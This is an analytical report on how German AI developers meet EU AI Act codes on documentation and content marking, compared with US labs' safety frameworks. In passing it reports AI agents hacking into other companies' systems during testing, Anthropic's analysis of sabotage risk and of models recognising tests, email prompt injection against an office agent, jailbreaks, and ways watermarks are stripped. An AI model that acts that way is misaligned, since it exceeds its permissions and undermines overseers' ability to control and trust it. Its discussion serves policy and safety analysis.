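The form has no entry for the results of safety tests. Aleph Alpha would not have to report how often Pharia gave unsafe answers, and Black Forest Labs would not have to disclose the failure rates behind its comparison of FLUX.2 with other models. A developer can therefore fill in the whole form for a model that readily produces harmful output. A downstream provider, such as a bank building a chatbot, could ask about such weaknesses, because the chapter also entitles it to further information it needs to understand a model's limitations.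 This right does not extend to the public.

### What outsiders can check

Authorities see the parts of the form meant for them only on request, and they must keep the contents confidential. The code encourages developers to publish the information but doesn't require it, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a signatory has filled in the form.

The EU AI Act requires every provider, including providers of open-source models, to publish a summary of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary should help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. An illustrator, for example, might use it to find out whether a developer had collected pictures from a site that hosts her work.

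Black Forest Labs' summary for FLUX 3 is the clearest public evidence of compliance by either company. It is dated 1 August 2026, one day before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. It lists the provider as Black Forest Labs Inc. in San Francisco, with the Freiburg company as its authorised representative in the EU. The legal provider of Germany's best-known image model is therefore American, but the Act still applies to FLUX because it also covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU.

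The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, evaluated the Black Forest Labs summary three days later. It gave the document itself about 93 out of 100 for transparency and 79 for usefulness. The general information section scored 67 for transparency and 37 for clarity. These scores measure how well the company reported on its data, not whether it collected the data lawfully.

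The summary was still an improvement on what the company had said before. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), revised in June, mentions data from third parties, contractors, users and the company itself, and gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens". It describes the types of data but would not help the illustrator.

Aleph Alpha has published model cards and a technical report on Kolibri. Its *Overview* states that Pharia's training data complied with EU and national law on copyright and privacy. A rights holder can't verify this without knowing which sources the company used.

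### Aleph Alpha's reasons for signing

In its post about signing the code, Aleph Alpha says the AI Office invited it to help draft the code. The company praises the code's transparency towards customers and authorities, its lighter demands on small companies, and its enforcement through dialogue. It says the code reflects values the company has championed "from the beginning".

Much of this is consistent with the company's position in 2023, when Jonas Andrulis supported transparency but objected to vague legal terms and the cost for small developers. A form that lists exactly what to document and a regulator that answers questions before it imposes fines both reduce those problems.

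Other parts of the post are harder to reconcile with that position. Andrulis had argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI, but the code covers the models. He had also wanted to leave copyright to copyright law, but Aleph Alpha now lists adherence to copyright law among the standards it helped bring into the code. The company also writes that progress "does not come from resisting rules", although it had lobbied against rules for models less than two years before.

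Aleph Alpha may have changed its mind, but by July 2025 the duties were also law, and signing was probably the easiest way to comply. The code requires the company mainly to keep records and respect copyright, which is much less than the broad risk duties Andrulis had opposed. The signature shows that Aleph Alpha accepts light duties on models, but not that it would accept mandatory safety tests.

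### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how. It generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for pictures, sound and video, because no single method is reliable enough.

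#### Signed metadata

Under the code, a file's metadata records whether AI generated or altered the content. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, interprets the code's passage on provenance information as a reference to C2PA, a format that many camera and software companies use (IPTC, 2026).

A digital signature makes this record hard to forge. The provider's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the picture or the record since.

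But anyone can remove the record altogether by taking a screenshot, and some websites delete metadata when users upload pictures. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. Under the code, signatories are to prohibit deliberate removal in their terms, which Black Forest Labs' usage policy already does. For open-source models, a note in the documentation is enough.

#### Watermarks

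A watermark is part of the content itself. In a simple version for pictures, the software makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker according to a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. To look for the watermark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by the matching number in the pattern and averages the results.

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative values largely cancel out. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture with ordinary contrast, the average would usually be within 0.1 of zero. In a marked picture it would be about 1. If compression halved the pattern's strength, the average would still be about 0.5, so the detector would find the pattern easily.

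Cropping is a bigger problem for this simple method. If someone cuts one column of pixels from the left edge, every remaining pixel lines up with the wrong number in the pattern, and the average falls back to about zero. A better detector tries many positions or uses a pattern that survives such shifts. Under the code, marks should withstand cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as this is technically feasible. An attacker can also have another image model redraw the picture, which may replace the marked pixels while leaving the scene almost unchanged.

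Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. One method secretly divides the possible words into two halves at each step and makes the model favour one half. In ordinary text, about half the words come from the favoured half. If the watermark raises the share to 65%, a text of 200 tokens contains about 130 favoured ones instead of 100, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. A text of 20 tokens would contain at least 13 favoured ones by chance about once in eight times, so it makes sense that the code exempts texts below 200 tokens. Rewording can destroy the pattern even in a longer text.

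#### Detection

Signatories must provide a tool, normally free of charge, that lets journalists and others check for watermarks. They must delete the material people submit immediately after checking it. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the tool is expensive to run, but may never charge authorities, fact-checkers or researchers.

A detector usually detects only its own provider's watermark, so a journalist checking a file might have to try dozens of detectors. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared tool or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use.

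According to the code, detection that doesn't rely on a mark was not mature enough in June 2026. The researchers who linked Operation Overload's riot pictures to FLUX had to use this kind of detector because the pictures contained no metadata. A surviving watermark would have given them stronger evidence.

#### Models that users run themselves

Both kinds of marking work best when the provider runs the model, because anyone who downloads FLUX can leave out the marking software.

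If Black Forest Labs included its secret signing key in the download, a user could extract it and sign anything, including a genuine photograph that they wanted people to dismiss as fake. The code therefore relaxes the rule on protecting keys where the provider can't store them securely, and gives local use as an example. The exception is sensible, but it makes signatures from home computers much less trustworthy.

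| Event | Signed metadata | Watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Should survive |
| Someone crops the picture | Lost, or the signature no longer matches | Should survive |
| Another AI model redraws the picture | Usually lost | May be lost |
| A local user leaves out the marking software | Never added | Never added, unless it is built into the model |

A developer can train a model so that its weights produce the watermark themselves. This makes the watermark harder to avoid, because the user has to alter or replace part of the model. The code encourages this method but does not require it. During the drafting, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models. The request was reasonable, because a propagandist who downloads a model is especially unlikely to leave the watermark on.

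#### What the German signatories accepted

The code has one section for providers, who develop AI systems, and another for deployers, who use them professionally. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that had signed both. Aleph Alpha had signed only the providers' section, while Black Forest Labs had signed both.

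A company that signs a section of a code must accept all of it. Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs have therefore both agreed to mark output, provide detection tools and test how well these work. Black Forest Labs has also agreed to label deepfakes that it publishes itself, for example in its advertising. Aleph Alpha's customers have their own labelling duties, whether or not Aleph Alpha signs up to those duties. For example, a ministry that used Kolibri to write a public statement on housing policy would have to disclose this unless an exception applied, such as the one for text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for.

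The providers' duty applies to complete AI systems, but model developers may sign voluntarily to help their customers comply. This matters to companies that build apps on FLUX. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that many such companies will need their suppliers' help with marking but remain responsible for the result. The Commission's list does not show whether Black Forest Labs signed only for its hosted services or also for its downloadable models.

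Systems released since 2 August 2026 have had to comply from the start, and older ones had until 2 December. FLUX 3.1 Image was released on 3 December, so it had no transition period. The signatures alone don't show whether its watermark survives cropping. Black Forest Labs would have to publish its test results, or outsiders would have to test the watermark themselves.

### How voluntary the codes are

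Neither company had to sign, but both would have had to document models, respect copyright and mark output anyway. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) states that refusing to sign does not break the law. A company that refuses must show by other means that it complies, and it may face more questions from the authorities. A company that signs can withdraw later, but it then loses the advantages of signing.

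Meta, for example, refused to sign the 2025 code, which it said restricted innovation, but it still has to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It later signed the providers' section of the marking code.

The main benefit of signing is a more predictable relationship with the authorities. WSGR Data Advisor says that complying with the marking code creates a presumption that a company meets its legal duties. However, both codes state that following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so an authority could still find a violation. A signatory that ignored the code but met the legal duty in another way would not be breaking the law.

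German developers' signatures are therefore only partly voluntary commitments, because the law already imposes the duties and the companies chose only how to meet them. The codes would add more if a company applied them where the law doesn't require it to, for instance if Black Forest Labs followed the Safety and Security chapter for FLUX 3 without waiting to learn whether the Act requires it.

The EU also has an AI Pact, under which companies pledged to prepare for the Act early, and the G7, through its Hiroshima process, invites developers to report on how they manage risks. Companies join these separately from the two codes, so the signatures on the codes don't show whether either German company takes part.

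### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so the percentage matters only for companies with turnover above €500 million. The maximum for Aleph Alpha is €15 million, many times its last published annual revenue.

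The Commission used its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, possibly because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, publicised them that weekend. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

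The Commission did not name the recipients or their countries, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported. Black Forest Labs was probably not among those asked about missing summaries, because it had already published one for FLUX 3. Aleph Alpha had not yet released Kolibri, and its deadline for Pharia was a year away.

The AI Office can request information as an early step, then do its own evaluation of the model if the answers are inadequate. It has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A German software company could use that channel if Aleph Alpha did not answer its request for documentation.

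The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. It would therefore probably oversee the marking of images from Black Forest Labs' own service, while national authorities would check most apps that other companies build on FLUX. Neither regulator could easily check a copy of FLUX on a private computer.

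## German developers compared with US laboratories

The EU's code for general-purpose models requires a safety framework only from providers of systemic-risk models. The leading US laboratories published their first frameworks before the code existed, Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a year after that. Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs do not appear to have published a safety framework.

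The US frameworks are the obvious standard for comparison, but they are imperfect because Anthropic has since weakened its most important promise and all three laboratories set their thresholds for much more capable models.

### What the US frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, names four capabilities that call for stronger safeguards.

| Capability | Threshold |
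| --- | --- |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use one |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Sabotage by an AI system | People rely heavily on the system, and it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
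| Automated research | The model can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

In Anthropic's hypothetical example of the doubling, more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year. Twice the usual progress would mean two such steps in one year, making training 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

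Even so, the thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic no longer ties them to fixed tests or lists of safeguards, because it thinks nobody can yet specify these far in advance. Instead, it expects developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe. In February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

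Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks its case on sabotage into numbered claims, for example that the expected harm from known faults in the models' goals is low. It also lists reasons the case could be wrong, such as that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can therefore dispute a particular claim, which isn't possible with a general assurance that a company tests its models carefully.

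Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information. It must also get one whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. Reviews requested by the Trust may stay private. The research organisation METR questioned the methods behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

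The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Each area has two levels. At "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change.

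The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people and automated AI research. When a model reaches a misuse level, the company has to judge its safeguards adequate before releasing the model publicly.

None of the three US frameworks sets a threshold for sexual images of real people, the best-documented misuse of FLUX, so Black Forest Labs is not behind them on this subject. Anthropic limits its framework to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms through its usage policy and research. But OpenAI has been more open about results. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025, it published the share of test prompts on which the system avoided unsafe output, while Black Forest Labs has published only how FLUX.2 compares with other models.

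### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. But if Anthropic couldn't introduce the safeguards immediately, it could temporarily use other means to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

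The rewrite of 24 February removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model that has passed the automated-research threshold in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is under control, in which case Anthropic has to match their standard.

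If Anthropic had a model that could replace its research staff and a careless competitor were two months behind, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply. It would have no significant lead, and not all its competitors would be safe. The pressure to release would also be greatest in this situation. For a model that helps with biological weapons but can't automate research, Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections, but neither commitment applies.

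Anthropic says it made the change because the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the cautious developer could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company says this situation has not yet arisen. Black Forest Labs makes a similar argument for releasing weights, warning that users would otherwise turn to Chinese models with weaker protections.

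Anthropic's argument is a reasonable objection to pausing in every circumstance, but a developer can almost always point to a less careful competitor. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists the change among his criticisms of the company, according to thezvi. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with examples of costly restraint, including a delay to the model Mythos.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". In the same post, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He said no incident had prompted the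 delay.

The delay shows that a company may hold back a model even when its own rules don't require it to. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a competitor were about to overtake it, a case the old promise covered but the new rules leave open.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

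Crossing the highest threshold therefore did not prevent the model's release. The framework allows this, since it requires OpenAI to halt only until it has suitable safeguards. But OpenAI also decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and it had a strong commercial interest in releasing its best model.

The threshold did have some effect, because it required OpenAI to say publicly that the model was dangerous and to restrict who could use its most dangerous abilities. A developer without thresholds could have released the same model without doing either. An open-weight developer could not have restricted access in this way.

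A framework also doesn't guarantee that a company keeps control of its models during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times, citing Reuters). No comparable incident involving a German model is known, but German models are less capable, so the lack of known incidents is weak evidence about the quality of their developers' precautions.

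### Joint commitments without German companies

No German company takes part in the three best-known joint safety initiatives of the large AI developers.

#### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The companies came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East and included Mistral of France and Cohere, but none was German. Nvidia and Magic from the US and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions on 7 February 2025.

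Aleph Alpha could have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, when it was still developing Pharia. Black Forest Labs had not launched publicly by then, but it could have asked to join later, as Magic did. If Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha goes ahead, Aleph Alpha's researchers may eventually come under the commitments, because Cohere has signed them.

Signing has led most companies to publish something. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes frameworks from Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so developers other than the US giants can write one. The promise not to deploy has held up less well. Anthropic made that promise in 2024, but its policy requires delays only when competitors are far behind or equally careful, which is hard to reconcile with the promise.

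#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for safety research and information sharing. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026, the list of announcements on its website showed no new members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

A member of the forum must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, which probably excludes Aleph Alpha. Black Forest Labs is close to the frontier in image and video generation, but the forum might not count that. Members must also publish guidelines for evaluating large risks and prove that their safety reviews can lead them to delay or suspend a release. Neither company has published evidence that it would meet these conditions.

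Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum may learn about new risks later than its members do. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities, including jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. If OpenAI discovered one, it could warn Google within days, while Aleph Alpha might have to wait until somebody published it.

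#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to introduce internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, and outside audits. A committee of each company's board is to oversee these measures, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

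It is unsurprising that no German company signed the accord, since the White House was addressing the largest US developers. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) shows that the accord still had the same six parties in early December. They had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so there had been little time for the accord to change how anyone tests a model.

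### The practices side by side

The table compares what the companies have made public. A company may have internal rules or results where it says "not found".

| Developer | Published thresholds | Pre-release testing | Outside testers | Published results | Incident reporting | Halting rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleph Alpha | Not found | Yes, on unsafe answers (Pharia) | Not found | Failure rates for Pharia, without the prompts | Not found | Not found |
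| Black Forest Labs | Not found | Yes, mainly on sexual and abusive images | ActiveFence and Cinder | Comparative rates for FLUX.2 | Reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children | Not found |
| Cohere | None for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Some, for its Command A model | Not found | Corrects "significant regressions" before launch |
| Anthropic | Four capabilities | Yes | Yes | Risk reports and system cards | To the EU's AI Office | Conditional on competitors |
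| OpenAI | Two levels in each of three areas | Yes | Yes | System cards | To the EU's AI Office | Until safeguards are ready |
| Google DeepMind | Several capability levels | Yes | Yes | Model cards and framework reports | To the EU's AI Office | No public release without adequate safeguards |

All six developers test their models before release. The German companies differ from the US laboratories mainly in their thresholds and halting rules. Neither Aleph Alpha nor Black Forest Labs appears to have set a test result that would have stopped a release, so both could decide what was acceptable after seeing the figures.

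The European Commission lists the three US laboratories as full signatories of the general-purpose AI code, so they have promised to report serious incidents involving their systemic-risk models. Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs signed the same code, but the promise doesn't apply to models below the systemic-risk tier. If someone used Kolibri in a serious cyberattack, the code would probably not require Aleph Alpha to tell the AI Office.

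Black Forest Labs does better than Aleph Alpha on outside testing. Cinder's tests addressed the actual misuse of FLUX more directly than a biological weapons test would have.

Black Forest Labs uses the marginal-risk argument to justify open releases. Anthropic's policy allows the same argument but attaches conditions. If the company considers the total risk from the industry's models high and still wants to proceed because its own share is small, it must report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

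Black Forest Labs could adopt a simple version of these conditions without setting any thresholds for catastrophic risk. It would state the absolute failure rate, explain why it considers the release justified despite that rate, and have someone outside the product team sign the decision.

### Other German developers

Several other German organisations develop AI models, and their public commitments on safety depend largely on what they sell.

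In November 2024, OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded consortium led by two Fraunhofer institutes, released Teuken-7B, which it trained on all 24 official EU languages. The consortium warns in the model card that Teuken produces some biased and invented answers. SOOFI, a newer consortium, published the open model Soofi S with a paper on how it built the model. Outsiders can test both models without permission, which partly makes up for a small research project's limited testing budget. They can also alter the models, as they can with Kolibri.

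The AI ethics policy of SAP, the software company in Walldorf, prohibits some uses of AI and sends risky ones to an internal committee for review. This is a kind of halting rule, but it depends on a product's purpose, so it would not catch a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at writing malware. One of SAP's own models, RPT-1, predicts missing values in business tables, such as the date on which a customer will pay. Such a model can't explain how to make a weapon, although its wrong predictions can be costly.

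The Cologne translation company DeepL has concentrated on confidentiality. It advertises independent security certifications and promises paying customers that it will not use their texts to train its models. Confidentiality is the main concern for a law firm translating a contract. But DeepL now also sells an agent that carries out office tasks in other software, and the agent could follow an instruction hidden in an email, which confidentiality rules alone don't prevent.

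Helsing in Munich develops AI for weapons and military aircraft. It says it works for democracies, and that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions made with its HX-2 strike drone. An operator in the loop has to approve a strike, while an operator on the loop supervises the system and can intervene. If a drone identifies a target a few seconds before impact, an operator on the loop may have too little time to notice a mistake.

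Helsing has a good reason not to publish detailed test results, since an enemy could learn from them how to deceive the drone. But without them, the public cannot judge how often the system confuses a civilian vehicle with a military one. The EU AI Act does not require Helsing to publish them because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

None of these organisations appeared on the Commission's list of signatories to the general-purpose code in September 2026. For Helsing and SAP's table model, that is probably because the duties don't apply. The code would be more relevant to Teuken and Soofi S, which are general language models, although open-source developers are exempt from much of the required documentation.

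### The case that such frameworks don't fit

One explanation for the gap is that the US frameworks address dangers that German models don't pose. The aligned version of Pharia solved about one in six grade-school arithmetic problems, so it could hardly replace a team of researchers or a world-leading weapons expert. An image generator couldn't replace either of them.

Lawmakers have set similar thresholds. The EU uses 10²⁵ training operations, while California and New York use 10²⁶ (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Training Pharia took about 1/226 of the California and New York threshold. Anthropic wants outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, but says these bodies should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

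In November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, about as many people as Black Forest Labs employs. It also built an automated system to search for jailbreaks in its protections against biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the system was meant to match or exceed the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. If Black Forest Labs spent its limited safety budget on a similar system, it would have less left for dealing with the sexual images that people actually make with FLUX.

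This argument is convincing for most of the capabilities in the US frameworks. For example, a rule requiring Black Forest Labs to halt FLUX, its image model, if it can design a virus would look responsible but have no practical effect.

The weakness of a developer's models is a less convincing reason for having no thresholds at all. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and small models are improving. FLUX 3 Image Klein outperformed a FLUX.2 model with far more parameters, and Kolibri can use tools that Pharia could not. A developer that relies on its models being weak should check periodically that they still are.

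Aleph Alpha could do such a check cheaply by running a version of each new language model without refusals on published tests of biology and hacking skills. If the model did no better than older open models that have caused no known harm of this kind, Aleph Alpha could stop there. Only a clear improvement would lead to expensive tests with experts. Anthropic suggests letting one analysis cover a whole category of models, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat it for every release.

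### The case for thresholds on open weights, video and robots

The opposing view is that German developers create different risks, which also need stated limits. The strongest reason is the release of open weights, which lets anyone run a model without filters or monitoring. Anthropic treats the theft of model weights as one of the main routes to catastrophe because a thief could do the same.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic worries about theft only for models with dangerous capabilities, and nobody has shown that Pharia or Kolibri has capabilities that dangerous. Openness is therefore a reason to test language models of this size carefully before release, but it isn't by itself evidence that they are dangerous.

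FLUX is different because the harm has already happened, with well over a thousand published adapters that depict real people. Each victim suffers individually, so the harm never reaches the scale that Anthropic or OpenAI means by "catastrophic", which is why their frameworks leave it out. The harm is no less suitable for a threshold, and nudity in a picture of an identifiable person is much easier to recognise than dangerous progress towards a new biological weapon.

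#### What a threshold would cost

Black Forest Labs could promise to release a model only if fewer than one in 1,000 attempts produced a prohibited picture. To support that claim, it would need about 3,000 varied attempts without a single failure. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure would be only about 5%:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Generating 3,000 pictures at nine seconds each would take seven and a half hours on one home graphics card. Checking them at ten seconds each would take a reviewer a little over eight hours. Writing good prompts would take longer, and the company would have to repeat the test on fine-tuned copies. But Cinder already used about 3,800 prompts, so the effort of testing can't explain why Black Forest Labs hasn't named a limit.

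The legal risk is a better explanation for some tests. For child sexual abuse material, the company may not be allowed to generate the pictures it would need to count. It could instead test separately whether a model draws children and whether it draws realistic nudity, and set the limit on nudity.

A strict threshold might also be impossible to meet after fine-tuning. If every open model failed it, the rule would effectively ban releasing weights. Black Forest Labs would repeat its objection about Chinese models, and could be right. The company could respond by setting one limit for the unaltered model and another for how much training it takes to break the protection. The second limit would be harder to choose, but publishing the measurement would at least let others judge whether FLUX is as difficult to misuse as the company expects.

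The EU's ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent makes a company's own threshold less necessary, because the law now requires adequate precautions. But the law doesn't specify a failure rate. A company that set one in advance could defend its precautions more clearly if an authority later asked why it had considered them adequate.

#### Video and robots

The evidence is weaker for video. FLUX 3 can produce speech and convincing facial expressions, and fake videos made up most of the recent output of the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload. But nobody has shown that the campaign used a German video model, or that its videos changed many people's minds. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation is the closest US equivalent, but it concerns severe, large-scale harm.

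A narrower limit would suit Black Forest Labs better. The company could measure how often FLUX 3 produces a believable clip of a named politician saying something they never said, first from a written description and then from an uploaded photograph. It would have to decide how to treat satire, which uses the same ability for a legitimate purpose. For satire, labelling the clips as AI-generated might be better than refusing to make them.

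Robots are the clearest argument against a threshold on the model. If a FLUX-controlled arm moves towards a worker's hand, the factory shouldn't depend on the model to stop it. A separate sensor can cut the power whatever the model does. Safety engineers therefore test the complete machine, and the same model may be harmless in a small gripper but dangerous in a large industrial arm. Aleph Alpha's old argument for regulating uses is much stronger for robots than for image adapters.

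This approach would work less well if Black Forest Labs released the weights of a robot model for general use. A hobbyist may have no sensor that cuts the power, and a developer can't inspect every workshop. Before such a release, the company could test how often the model ignores a stop command or moves when a person is in the way, and decide in advance how many failures would be too many.
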